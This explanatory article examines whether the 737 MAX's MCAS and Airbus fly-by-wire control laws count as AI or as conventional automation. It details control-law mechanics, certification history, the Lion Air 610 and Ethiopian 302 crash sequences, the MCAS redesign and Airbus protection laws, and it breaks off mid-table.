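# Are the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS and Airbus fly-by-wire flight controls AI or ordinary automation?

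## Flight controls, certification and the question of what counts as AI

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a software function of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. When the wing meets the oncoming air at a steep angle, MCAS moves the horizontal tail to bring the nose down, without a command from the pilots. Airbus airliners from the A320 onward have fly-by-wire controls, in which the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Whether such software is artificial intelligence (AI) or ordinary automation depends on how it works and on the definition of AI.

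Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff, Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people in total. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) found that false data from a single sensor had activated MCAS, which then trimmed the nose down.

Two catalogs of AI accidents include these crashes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 3* covers the Lion Air crash and lists Boeing as the alleged developer of "an AI system", although an annotator added that it was "unclear whether the MCAS system relied on machine learning" or on sophisticated rules. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents. Its entry *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) classes MCAS as AI because it "makes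 automated decisions based on sensor data". A second entry, *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020), gives the reason that the system "infers from sensor inputs". These explanations carry little authority, because the monitor generates them with AI and the OECD asks readers not to report them as its official view. They are still a fair example of how a machine that acts by itself and does great harm comes to be called AI.

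### Pitch, trim and angle of attack

Pitch is the angle of an airplane's nose above or below the horizon. Pilots control it mainly with the elevator, a hinged surface along the rear edge of the horizontal tail. The FAA's *Flight Controls*, a chapter of the agency's handbook for pilots, explains that pulling the control column back swings the elevator's trailing edge up. The air then presses the tail down harder than it does in level flight, and the airplane rotates about its center of gravity, raising the nose. Pushing the column forward does the reverse.

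A pilot must apply a steady force to the column to hold the elevator away from its neutral position, and trim relieves the pilot of that force. On small airplanes, a small tab on the elevator usually provides trim. Most jet transports instead pivot the horizontal stabilizer, the large surface to which the elevator attaches. A motor turns a jackscrew, a long threaded rod, which raises or lowers the stabilizer's front edge. A trimmed airplane holds its pitch with the pilot's hands off the controls until a change of power, speed or flap setting requires new trim.

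The pilot has two ways of moving the nose: the elevator for quick changes and the stabilizer for the nose's steady tendency to pitch up or down. The stabilizer is the larger surface, and if it moves far enough, the crew cannot counter it with the elevator alone. In its review of the MAX, the FAA found that repeated MCAS commands could put the stabilizer that far out of trim.

Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from pitch, the angle of the nose relative to the horizon, because the air does not always arrive horizontally. An airplane climbing along a path 10 degrees above the horizon with its nose at 15 degrees has an angle of attack of about 5 degrees. Lift increases with angle of attack up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle, the airflow separates from the top of the wing and lift drops, which is a stall. A wing can stall at any speed. In a steep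 turn, for instance, the wing has to produce more lift than in level flight, so the pilot pulls back and raises the angle of attack, bringing the wing closer to a stall.

Designers have long fitted airplanes with devices that push the nose down when the airplane gets too slow or too steep. Transport jets commonly have a stick pusher, which moves the control column forward. Some of these devices contain no electronics, such as the elevator down spring, which helps airplanes whose center of gravity sits far back. If such an airplane slows in turbulence, the air flowing over the trim tab becomes too weak to hold the elevator in its nose-down position. The spring then pulls the elevator into that position, lowering the nose so that the airplane gains speed and does not stall. Because a spring can lower the nose without the pilot asking for it, such a movement is not evidence of AI.

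The 737 MAX measures angle of attack with two vanes, one on each side of the forward fuselage. Each vane is a small fin that pivots to line up with the passing air, like a weathervane, and a sensor on its shaft converts the rotation into an electrical signal. If a repair shop sets the sensor's zero wrongly, the vane still swings freely, but the signal is always off by about the same amount. Indonesian investigators traced the faulty readings on the Lion Air aircraft to this kind of miscalibration.

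### What a control law is

A control law is the rule a flight computer uses to turn sensor readings and pilot inputs into movements of the control surfaces. Boeing defines the term as "a set of software that performs flight control function or task" and applies it to MCAS.

The simplest autopilots show the principle. A single-axis autopilot keeps the wings level: a gyroscopic instrument senses how far the airplane has banked, and a servo, a small powered actuator, moves the ailerons, the surfaces on the wings that roll the airplane. With invented but plausible numbers, its law might read

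aileron angle = −0.5 × bank angle − 0.25 × roll rate,

where the angles are in degrees, the roll rate is in degrees per second, and positive values mean "to the right". Suppose a gust tips the airplane 10 degrees to the right and for a moment it hangs there. The law commands 5 degrees of aileron to the left, and the airplane starts to roll back. By the time the bank has shrunk to 4 degrees the airplane may be rolling left at 8 degrees per second. The two terms are now −2 and +2, the command is zero, and the ailerons are already neutral before the wings are level. At 2 degrees of bank, if the roll has not slowed, the law commands 1 degree of aileron to the right, which brakes the roll. Without the second term the ailerons would go on pushing left until the wings were level, and the airplane would tend to swing past.

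In this feedback loop, the output changes the airplane's motion, the sensors measure the new motion, and the computer calculates again, many times a second. The two multipliers are called gains, and engineers choose them by analysis, simulation and flight test. If a gain is too high, each correction overshoots the last and the airplane rocks from side to side. Engineers therefore work out how much higher the gain could go (the gain margin) and how much delay the loop could tolerate (the phase margin) before the oscillation would grow. The FAA's 1988 *Special Conditions* for the A320, a set of extra requirements, made Airbus show either that nothing could unintentionally alter the signals of its electronic controls or that stable margins would remain if something did.

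Real control laws are longer, with many inputs, gains that vary with speed, timers, limits, and conditions that switch a function on or off. Boeing says MCAS, for example, works only in manual flight, with the flaps up and at an elevated angle of attack. But these are still rules that people wrote in full before the airplane flew, and the computer carries them out. By the OECD monitor's reasoning, the wing-leveling autopilot would be AI too, since it also acts automatically on what a sensor measures.

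A control law can learn. The FAA's handbook describes NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, a research project in which a neural network used errors in the feedback loop to adjust the controls. NASA wanted to let pilots land an aircraft with a damaged airframe or a failed control surface. In such a system, engineers specify how the network adapts, and the numbers that govern the airplane come partly from data gathered in flight.

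### Cables, hydraulics and fly-by-wire

In the oldest designs, and in many light aircraft today, rods, cables and pulleys connect the pilot's controls directly to the control surfaces. On faster and heavier airplanes, the air load on the surfaces is too great for a pilot to move them by strength alone, so designers added hydraulic power. The control column still moves cables, but the cables open valves, and pressurized fluid moves the surfaces.

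The 737 belongs to this second generation. Its control column is mechanically linked to the hydraulic units that move the elevator, and computers are additions to this arrangement. One addition is the speed trim system, which the 737 MAX shares with its predecessor, the 737 NG. In manual flight, this system automatically moves the stabilizer as the airplane departs from its trimmed speed. MCAS is part of the speed trim system. It moves the stabilizer while the pilot flies, and does not act between the pilot and the elevator.

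Fly-by-wire replaces the mechanical path with computers that receive the pilot's inputs as electrical signals and command the hydraulic actuators. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) for the A321neo XLR, a long-range member of the A320 family, describe the electronic system as the source of the actual surface commands for all three axes. An Airbus pilot's side-stick movement is in effect a request, and a control law calculates the corresponding elevator movement on every flight, from takeoff to landing. MCAS, by contrast, stays idle on an ordinary flight unless a false sensor reading triggers it.

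Both airplanes combine fly-by-wire and mechanical controls. The MAX has fly-by-wire spoilers, the panels that rise from the top of the wing to reduce lift. The original A320 kept mechanical control of the rudder and stabilizer trim, enough to keep the airplane flying for a time if the electronics failed. When the FAA consulted on its requirements for the A320, one commenter wanted an independent mechanical backup for the whole system. The agency declined, citing the record of fly-by-wire in military aircraft, the space shuttle and the secondary controls of commercial airplanes. It also pointed out that the rudder and trim already had mechanical control. The fly-by-wire system needs electricity, so if both engine generators fail, a small turbine drops into the airstream to drive another generator. Batteries power the flight controls for the roughly seven seconds before that generator starts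 supplying electricity.

### Who certified which airplane

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft design, an aviation authority has to approve it by issuing a type certificate. The authority in the manufacturer's home country leads this process. Authorities elsewhere validate its work, meaning they review it and may add their own requirements without repeating the whole process.

The FAA led the certification of the 737 MAX. Boeing applied in June 2012 for an amended type certificate, which covers a changed version of an approved design, and received it in March 2017. The approved design dated from 1967, and the MAX is its fourth generation. After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel found that the MAX was subject to some requirements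 as they stood in 1967, some as they stood in 2012, and others from the years between. Under the Changed Product Rule, Boeing had to show compliance for the areas it had changed and those the changes affected, and it could leave the rest unassessed. The FAA also delegated a high percentage of the approvals to a unit of Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf.

Airbus applied to the French civil aviation authority, the DGAC, to certify the A320 in February 1984. It also applied to the FAA under a 1973 agreement by which France and the United States accept each other's certification work. The DGAC certified the airplane against French rules, and German, English and Dutch authorities took part in a joint certification in February 1988. The FAA compared the French requirements with its own and added those it thought were missing. The FAA's *Type Certification Data Sheet A28NM* (2003),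 which covers the A320 family, treats a DGAC-approved flight manual as equivalent to an FAA-approved one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since taken over the French role and lists itself as the certifying authority for the A320 series (EASA, 2025).

Both airplanes are thus "FAA-certified", but in different senses. The FAA or people acting for it made the original findings that the MAX's design met the rules, while for the A320 the FAA accepted another authority's findings and concentrated on the differences. In Europe, EASA validates the FAA's certification of Boeing's airplanes, and this can be more than a formality. According to the Belfer Center's *Boeing 737 Max Crashes*, EASA carried out its own review before the MAX returned to European service. It judged the modified airplane safe but still specified further changes for Boeing to make.

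### AI, severity and novelty

Arguments about MCAS tend to conflate three largely unrelated questions: whether a system is AI, how severe its failure would be, and whether it counts as a new function.

Definitions of AI differ, but they generally depend on how a system produces its outputs, especially on whether people wrote all of its rules. Engineers grade the severity of a failure separately, by what would happen to the airplane and the people in it if a function failed or acted when it should not. The scale goes up to "catastrophic", and the grade determines how much redundancy and checking the design needs. Severity doesn't depend on whether something is AI, since a snapped steel cable can be catastrophic and a neural network that forecasts how many meals to load has no effect on safety, whatever it predicts.

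When existing standards are inadequate for a design feature, the FAA calls the feature "novel or unusual" and writes special conditions for it. The agency compares the feature with "the state of technology envisioned" in the standards, which were written around control columns and cables. It classified the A320's electronic flight controls as novel or unusual in 1988. Thirty-five years later, when fly-by-wire airliners were in service all over the world, it still applied the phrase to the A321neo XLR's side-sticks and, in another set of FAA *Special Conditions*, to the same airplane's electronic flight control system. A feature can therefore be novel in this sense even if it is decades old and involves no AI.

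The important judgments about MCAS concerned how severe its risks were and how new the software was. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing's safety analysis did not rate the system-level risks as catastrophic, so the company's engineers let MCAS rely on one sensor, according to the aviation news service AINonline (2020). The inspector general also found that Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of the existing speed trim system that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA gave it little emphasis in certification. Neither judgment required deciding whether MCAS was AI, and classifying it as ordinary automation would not have corrected either one.

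## How MCAS worked and what it did on the accident flights

### Why Boeing added MCAS

The engines of the 737 MAX are larger than those of the 737 NG, so Boeing had to mount them higher and farther forward. Early in the design work, its engineers found that the new engines and their casings pushed the nose up at a high angle of attack and a middling Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both crash investigations, traces MCAS to this discovery. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing studied several remedies, then changed some of the airplane's aerodynamics and added a new function, MCAS, to the speed trim system.

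FAA rules require a certain pull on the control column to hold the nose up in a tight turn or near a stall. The MAX's engines helped raise the nose, so the column felt lighter than the rules allow at a few extreme combinations of speed and maneuver. To make the column heavier, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot pulled, so the pilot had to pull harder to keep raising the angle of attack. Once the maneuver was over, MCAS moved the stabilizer back. Airliners rarely fly in these conditions, but the FAA found that the MAX could not meet its rules without MCAS or something comparable.

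In March 2016, Boeing decided that MCAS should also improve the airplane's behavior near a stall at low Mach numbers with the flaps up. Control surfaces are less effective at low speed, so the stabilizer has to move farther to achieve the same result. MCAS had needed only small stabilizer movements in fast turns, but it could now make large ones in slow flight, including in the minutes after takeoff.

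### The original control law

MCAS ran in the airplane's two flight control computers, with one of them in charge on any given flight. The FAA's review and KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's accident investigators on Lion Air 610, describe the law in enough detail to write it as steps:

1. Check that the airplane is in the air, the autopilot is off and the flaps are fully up.
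2. Read the angle of attack from one sensor, on the same side as the computer in charge.
3. Compare the reading with a threshold that varies with Mach number. If the reading is lower, do nothing.
4. If it is higher, move the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second.
5. Stop after a set amount of movement, which the computer looks up from the angle of attack and the Mach number. The largest amount is 2.5 degrees, at low Mach.
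6. When the reading drops well below the threshold, move the stabilizer back to where it started and reset.
7. If a pilot presses the electric trim switches on the control wheel, stop and let the pilot's command move the stabilizer. If the reading is still high five seconds after the pilot lets go, return to step 4.

Because of step 2, the outcome depended partly on luck. After the airplane is powered up, the left computer is in charge first, and the two then alternate from flight to flight. A faulty left sensor's readings could reach MCAS only when the left computer was in charge, and MCAS did not check them against the right sensor's.

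The unit that passes sensor readings to the computer checked for electrical faults, such as a broken circuit, and marked the affected readings as invalid. But a bent vane or a badly calibrated sensor can still have a working circuit. In that case, the unit marked the wrong reading as "valid", and the computer used it.

KNKT states that step 7 assumed a crew using the trim switches would continue until the airplane was fully back in trim. On that assumption, a reading that was still high five seconds later meant MCAS was needed again. The control law could not distinguish a pilot who had finished trimming from one who had pressed the switch briefly and let go.

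Boeing also had to disable an older safeguard. On every 737, pulling the column back normally interrupts any nose-down trim command, so a pilot can stop unwanted trim by instinct. MCAS had to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing changed one of the switch units under the columns to bypass this interruption whenever MCAS was active. Pilots could still stop MCAS with the trim switches, or with two cutout switches on the center stand that disconnect the stabilizer's motor.

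### One cycle and several, in numbers

The cockpit scale for the stabilizer runs from 0 to about 17 units, and one unit equals one degree. Lower numbers mean more nose-down trim, and 0 is the nose-down limit. Ethiopian 302 took off with the trim at 5.6 units.

At low speed, a full activation moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, which takes about 9.3 seconds and would lower the trim from 5.6 to 3.1 units. At high speed, the movement is smaller and takes less time. For example, if the limit at some high Mach number were 0.6 degrees, the activation would last just over two seconds.

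If the sensor is stuck on a high reading and the pilots never touch the trim switches, MCAS makes this one movement and stops, because only a drop in the reading or a press of the switches resets it. The crew must then hold the nose up with the column for as long as the trim stays where it is.

If the pilot fully reverses each MCAS movement, the cycle repeats for as long as the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the sensor reading is wrong. With the flaps up, the pilot's switches move the stabilizer at about 0.2 degrees per second, judging by the flight recorders of both accident airplanes, so undoing 2.5 degrees takes about 12.5 seconds. MCAS starts again five seconds later. Each cycle, including the MCAS movement, lasts about 27 seconds and leaves the trim where it was.

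The dangerous case is a pilot who presses the switch only briefly. Take one-second presses, each worth 0.2 units:

| | Trim after MCAS moves | Trim after the pilot's press |
|---|---|---|
| First activation | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Second activation | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Third activation | 0 (end of travel) | |

Each MCAS command moved the stabilizer a fixed amount from its current position, and the control law set no limit on the total movement. If the pilot responded as soon as each movement ended, the stabilizer would reach the end of its travel about 34 seconds after the first activation began.

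### The Lion Air flight that landed

The airplane that crashed as Lion Air 610 had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the day before with the same fault and a different crew. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than its right one throughout the flight. The captain's stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, came on as the nose lifted for takeoff and ran until the airplane landed. The left-hand airspeed and altitude readings were also too low, because the airplane's computers use angle of attack to calculate both.

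When the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed back, and the cycle repeated several times before they noticed that the airplane was trimming by itself. The captain then moved the cutout switches to CUTOUT, shutting off the trim motor. When the captain later returned the switches to normal, the problem came back almost at once, and the captain shut the motor off again. The pilots turned the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight and worked through three checklists, including the one for a runaway stabilizer.

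After landing, the captain told an engineer about airspeed and altitude readings that disagreed and a warning light for the elevator's artificial feel. Nobody wrote in the log that the stick shaker had run continuously or that the crew had used the runaway stabilizer checklist. KNKT found that this omission made things harder for both the mechanics in Jakarta and the next crew, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

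### Lion Air Flight 610

Flight 610 took off at 6:20 local time the next morning, and the captain's stick shaker started as the nose came up. Within a minute, the two pilots' altimeter readings differed by more than 200 feet. The captain asked the first officer to do the memory steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer took more than three and a half minutes to find the matching checklist, and the cutout switches are part of a different procedure.

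MCAS first acted at 6:22:33, when the flaps finished retracting, and moved the trim from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about 10 seconds. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed nose-up for five seconds, while the airplane lost about 600 feet. Extending the flaps switched MCAS off, though nothing suggests that the crew knew this. They flew with the flaps out for almost two minutes. The flaps then went back up, with no discussion on the voice recording, and MCAS started again in the same second that they finished retracting, at 6:25:27.

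KNKT's timeline lists 21 MCAS activations over the next five minutes or so, one every 15 seconds on average. The captain cut most of them short and trimmed back. The second of these 21 activations lasted six seconds and moved the trim from 6.19 to 4.67 units. The captain then used the trim switches for eight seconds to bring it back to 6.27. For most of this period, the captain kept the trim between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, which left the airplane flyable. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the airspeed checklist aloud and answering a controller who kept issuing new headings.

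At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over the controls. The first officer mostly pressed the trim switches for less time than the captain had, and the trim ran away much as in the worked example.

| MCAS starts | Nose-down trim by MCAS | Nose-up trim by first officer | Resulting trim | Recorded pull on column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.5 units | |
| 6:31:15 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 3.4 units | 65 lb |
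| 6:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 6:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 units, before the last press | 93 lb |

The trim had been at 5.4 units when this sequence began. The first officer said twice that the airplane was flying down. The second time, the captain, who was talking to the controller about altitudes, replied that it was okay. By 6:31:46 the airplane was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. MCAS activated again at 6:31:53, a second before the flight data recording stopped. The stabilizer's motor had responded to commands throughout, so the crew can't have used the cutout switches.

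An alert reading AOA DISAGREE might have pointed the crew toward the sensor. Boeing intended every MAX to show it when the two angle-of-attack readings differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. The delivered software showed it only on airplanes with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20 percent of airlines had bought but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020. The alert contained no information about MCAS, and its checklist gave the pilots no action to take. But it shows that the airplane could already compare its two sensors and that MCAS did not use the comparison.

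### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days after the Lion Air crash and four months before Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. In it, the agency told MAX crews to use a revised runaway stabilizer procedure, including the cutout switches, if the airplane trimmed itself nose-down in this way. The agency had studied the Denpasar flight and concluded that an average crew with no warning could work out the problem.

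EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report by Ethiopia's accident investigators, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. At 8:38:44 local time, just after liftoff, the left angle-of-attack reading began to fluctuate, then jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second. The right sensor's reading never exceeded 15.3 degrees at this stage. An airliner climbing normally cannot have an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees, but MCAS's control law only compared the reading with a threshold, so it handled this one like any other high value.

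The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. The third attempt worked, and for 32 seconds the autopilot kept MCAS from activating. But the autopilot was also receiving false data, indicating that the airplane was flying below its minimum speed. It lowered the nose to accelerate, trimming down to 4.6 units. At 8:39:56 the autopilot disconnected by itself. The flaps, which the captain had ordered up a few seconds earlier, finished retracting at 8:40:00, and all the conditions for MCAS to activate were then met.

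MCAS first activated for nine seconds and moved the trim from 4.6 to 2.1 units, the full 2.5 degrees. By the end, the captain was pulling with about 90 pounds of force. The captain then trimmed nose-up for two seconds, which gained only 0.2 units, and five seconds later MCAS started again. The captain interrupted it about two seconds before it would have finished and held the nose-up trim switches for nine seconds. That reversed the second activation but little of the first, leaving the trim at 2.3 units.

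The first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. At about 8:40:38 the crew cut off the stabilizer motor. MCAS issued its next command five seconds later, but the stabilizer did not move.

The crew had used the cutout switches that saved the Denpasar flight, but the trim was still 2.3 units below its value before MCAS first acted. At the captain's rate of about 0.2 degrees per second, another 11 or 12 seconds on the trim switches would have made up the difference, and the crew could then have used the cutout switches within the five-second gap. Turning off the motor also turned off the pilots' electric trim, and both pilots now had to pull on the column. The nose rose when they pulled together and sank when only one of them pulled.

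The airplane was also gaining speed. The engines stayed near takeoff thrust for most of the flight, and at 8:41:21 the airspeed passed 340 knots, the MAX's maximum operating speed. Higher speed makes the trim wheel harder to turn by hand. The checklist that the FAA approved in 2020 includes an instruction to control airspeed with the thrust levers and a note that slowing down reduces the effort needed to turn the wheel.

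About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder logged two very short nose-up commands from the pilots' electric trim, and the stabilizer moved each time. The NTSB takes this as a sign that the cutout switches were no longer in the cutout position. At 8:43:21, about five seconds after the second command, MCAS ran for about five seconds and moved the trim from 2.3 to 1.0 units. The shorter movement is consistent with MCAS's smaller limits at higher Mach numbers. Within seconds the nose had dropped to almost 8 degrees below the horizon, and the pilots could not bring it back up by pulling with up to 110 pounds of force. At the end of the recording the airplane was flying at 500 knots with its nose more than 40 degrees down.

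### What the investigators concluded

KNKT attributed the Lion Air crash to a chain of factors, including MCAS, the badly calibrated sensor, and the crew's difficulty in coping with many alerts, repeated MCAS activations and radio calls. It blamed that difficulty partly on the situation and partly on weaknesses in manual flying, checklist use and communication that the pilots had already shown in training.

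The Ethiopian report gives a narrower probable cause. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes it as "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS, due to a false angle-of-attack reading. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, published separate comments on the report, a step that Flightradar24 describes as highly unusual. The NTSB (2023) disputed several findings and had earlier objected that the investigation paid too little attention to human performance.

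The trim data support the Ethiopian account of what pushed the nose down, because the large nose-down movements after flap retraction on both accident flights closely follow the timing of the control law. The data also lend some support to the NTSB's objection, because the stabilizer's final position depended heavily on how long a pilot pressed a switch and when the crew cut off the motor. The Denpasar flight shows that a crew could survive the fault, but it doesn't show that most crews would. Those pilots needed several cycles to see what was happening, and then switched the motor back on once before leaving it off. Boeing had assumed a much faster response in its safety analysis.

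### The redesigned control law

After the first crash, the FAA told Boeing to address the software. Boeing first focused on what activated and reset MCAS, then made broader changes as testing continued. The version the FAA approved in November 2020 keeps the original activation thresholds and the 2.5-degree maximum because the airplane's handling still needs MCAS.

| | Original law | Redesigned law |
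|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Both, with a comparison |
| What starts it | A reading above the threshold | A reading that rises past the threshold after the flaps are up and the autopilot is off |
| Effect of the pilot's trim switches | Stop MCAS, then allow a full new command after five seconds | Pause MCAS, after which only the unused part of the command can follow |
| Most nose-down movement in one high-angle event | 2.5 degrees per cycle, with no limit on cycles | 2.5 degrees in total |
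| Overall limit | None | MCAS shuts off while the column alone can still control the nose |

If the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computer turns off MCAS and the rest of the speed trim system until the flight ends, and a SPEED TRIM FAIL light comes on. The computer shuts them off because it cannot determine from two readings which one is right. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and brief differences in airflow on the two sides of the nose. The errors of about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on Ethiopian 302 were far above this limit.

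When the readings agree within that margin, the computer uses the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. Suppose the right sensor stays at 4 degrees while a fault makes the left one swing between 2 and 8. If the previous result was 4, the middle value remains 4, so the oscillation never reaches MCAS.

The redesigned MCAS can still run on a single sensor. If the airplane detects an electrical fault in one of its two sensors, it discards that reading and MCAS continues with the other. If the second sensor then gave a wrong reading that went undetected, which the FAA considers extremely improbable in the same flight, MCAS could command the stabilizer to move at most once. The original MCAS could have commanded it repeatedly in response to the same error.

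As a further backstop, the computer shuts off MCAS if the stabilizer moves too far from its position at the first activation for the pilots to hold level flight with the column. Boeing doesn't expect MCAS ever to reach this overall limit, given the other changes.

The review also found that a very unlikely fault inside one flight control computer, unrelated to the sensors, could have caused runaway stabilizer movement and required the crew to react quickly. Each computer now calculates what the other's trim commands should be. If the actual commands differ from that calculation for a total of one second, the checking computer takes over and blocks the faulty ones.

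### The MAX in late 2026

The FAA has since certified the two remaining members of the MAX family. It approved the smallest, the MAX 7, on August 3, 2026. It required updates to the plane's flight control software and crew alerting, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system (FAA, 2026). It approved the largest, the MAX 10, on October 20, with a new "enhanced angle-of-attack system" (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

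The new system checks each sensor before its reading reaches the flight controls. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five monitors based on how a healthy vane behaves. For instance, the vane should swing briefly to a high value at liftoff and return to near zero once the airplane has gained speed. A vane that jumps to a very high value and loses its heater current has probably hit a bird. If a sensor fails one of these checks, the software blocks its reading or substitutes a default value, and the pilots' displays show AOA FAIL and identify the faulty side.

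The monitors go beyond the 2020 redesign because they can identify which of the two sensors is wrong. More than two minutes after Lion Air 610 took off, its left sensor still read 18 degrees while the right one read −3. A reading like the left sensor's should fail the near-zero check. Boeing's engineers searched several million 737 flight records and say that the monitors would have caught every sensor failure in them. That is good evidence that the monitors can catch the kinds of failure that have already happened, but weaker evidence that they would catch new ones. If the monitors miss a failure, pilots can use a new switch to silence the stick shaker. Canada's regulator had asked for the switch because the constant noise and vibration make it harder to fly safely.

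Congress has required these changes on every MAX, with deadlines that run from the MAX 10's approval. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out the law. Starting one year after that approval, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to a MAX without the changes, and starting three years after it, no MAX may fly without them. The deadlines fall in October 2027 for new airplanes and October 2029 for those already in service. Until an airline retrofits its older MAXs, they continue to fly with the 2020 software, which compares two sensors.

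## How Airbus fly-by-wire control laws work

Boeing added MCAS to an airplane that pilots otherwise flew through cables and hydraulics. On the Airbus A320, computers interpret every side-stick movement according to a control law. They use normal law as long as they have enough reliable data. After certain failures they switch to alternate law, and after more serious ones to direct law, which gives the pilot the least assistance. The A318, A319 and A321 share the A320's system, and the larger A330 has a similar one.

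### What the side-stick commands

In a light airplane, pulling the control column sets the angle of the elevator, and the pilot judges whether the nose is rising fast enough. In normal law, pulling the side-stick sets a load factor, and the computers find the elevator angle that produces it. Load factor is lift divided by weight. It is 1 g in steady level flight, and at 2 g people on board feel twice as heavy.

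In Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the stick's position into a target motion, compare it with the motion that the sensors measure, and move the control surfaces to reduce the difference (Briere, Favre and Traverse, *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, 2001). Briere, Favre and Traverse all worked at Aerospatiale, the French company behind the system.

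With the stick centered, the target is about 1 g and the airplane keeps to its present path, whether level, climbing or descending. Pulling back raises the target and bends the path upward. Near level flight, the rate is

change in path angle per second = g × (n − 1) / V,

where g is the acceleration of gravity, n the load factor and V the speed. At 250 knots, or 129 meters per second, a pilot who commands 1.2 g steepens the path by 9.8 × 0.2 / 129 = 0.015 radians, about 0.9 degrees, each second. At 400 knots the same 1.2 g takes less elevator, because faster air presses harder on the surface, and the computers make that adjustment. Strictly, the law tracks a mixture of load factor and pitch rate that engineers call C* ("C-star").

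The computers also routinely move the entire horizontal stabilizer. If the elevator has to stay deflected to hold the commanded load factor, a function called auto-trim moves the stabilizer until the elevator can return to neutral.

Pushing the stick sideways sets a roll rate. The airplane keeps rolling while the pilot holds the stick over and stops rolling when the pilot centers it. Gusts and engine failures disturb the airplane less than with mechanical controls because the computers correct motion that nobody commanded. Briere and colleagues compare the computers to the inner loop of an autopilot and the pilot to the outer loop, which decides where to go.

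At 100 feet above the ground, the pitch law switches to a direct link between stick and elevator, without auto-trim, according to an Airbus training manual quoted in Code7700's *Airbus Control Laws*. The computers add a slight nose-down command, so the pilot has to pull back gently to land, as on a conventional airplane.

### The protections and their limits

Envelope protections keep the airplane within set limits even if the pilot holds the stick at its stop. They add their own commands to the pilot's, as Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (2006). Airbus has fitted them as standard on every program since the A320, according to Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023). Briere and colleagues give the following limits for the A320:

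| Quantity | Limit in normal law |
|---|---|
| Load factor | +2.5 g and −1.0 g |
| Pitch | 30° nose-up and 15° nose-down |
| Bank | 65° |
| Speed | 6 knots above the maximum operating speed |
| Angle of attack | A maximum that varies, mainly with Mach number |

Pulling the stick all the way back commands 2.5 g, the load factor limit, so no stick position commands more. A level turn at 65 degrees of bank takes 1 / cos 65° = 2.4 g, so the bank limit and the load factor limit nearly coincide. If the airplane goes too fast, the law raises the nose to slow it down.

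The stick normally sets load factor, but beyond an angle of attack called AlphaProt, it sets the angle of attack instead. Releasing the stick then returns the airplane to AlphaProt, and pulling it fully back gives AlphaMax, which is lower than the wing's stall angle. The computers also retract the speed brakes and stop auto-trim from raising the nose further. If the angle continues to rise toward AlphaMax, a function called alpha floor sets the engines to full takeoff thrust.

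Airbus' *Flight Tests Videos Tuning Low Speed Protections* (2023) calls this protection a "safety net" that plays no part in normal operations. If a crew suddenly has to avoid terrain, Airbus advises pulling the stick all the way back. The pilot does not have to judge how close the wing is to a stall, as long as the computers are receiving correct angle-of-attack data.

AlphaProt and AlphaMax both fall as the Mach number rises, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack at high Mach. In an A321 climbing at Mach 0.675, AlphaProt was 4.2 degrees and AlphaMax was 5.8 degrees, according to Germany's accident investigators, the BFU (2015).

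Airbus kept the same general scheme for the A330 and the four-engine A340, which share a flight control architecture. On the A340 it reinforced the angle-of-attack protection to suit the airplane's aerodynamics and added a law that controls pitch as the nose lifts for takeoff.

### Alternate and direct law

Normal law needs data from at least two independent sources that agree. Three air data and inertial reference units supply most of it. The air-data part of each unit calculates airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, and the inertial part measures acceleration and rotation. As these sources fail, the computers switch to laws that need less data.

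| Law | What the pilot's control sets in pitch | Protections | Typical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | All | None, or a single failure |
| Alternate | Load factor | Some | Failure of two air-data units |
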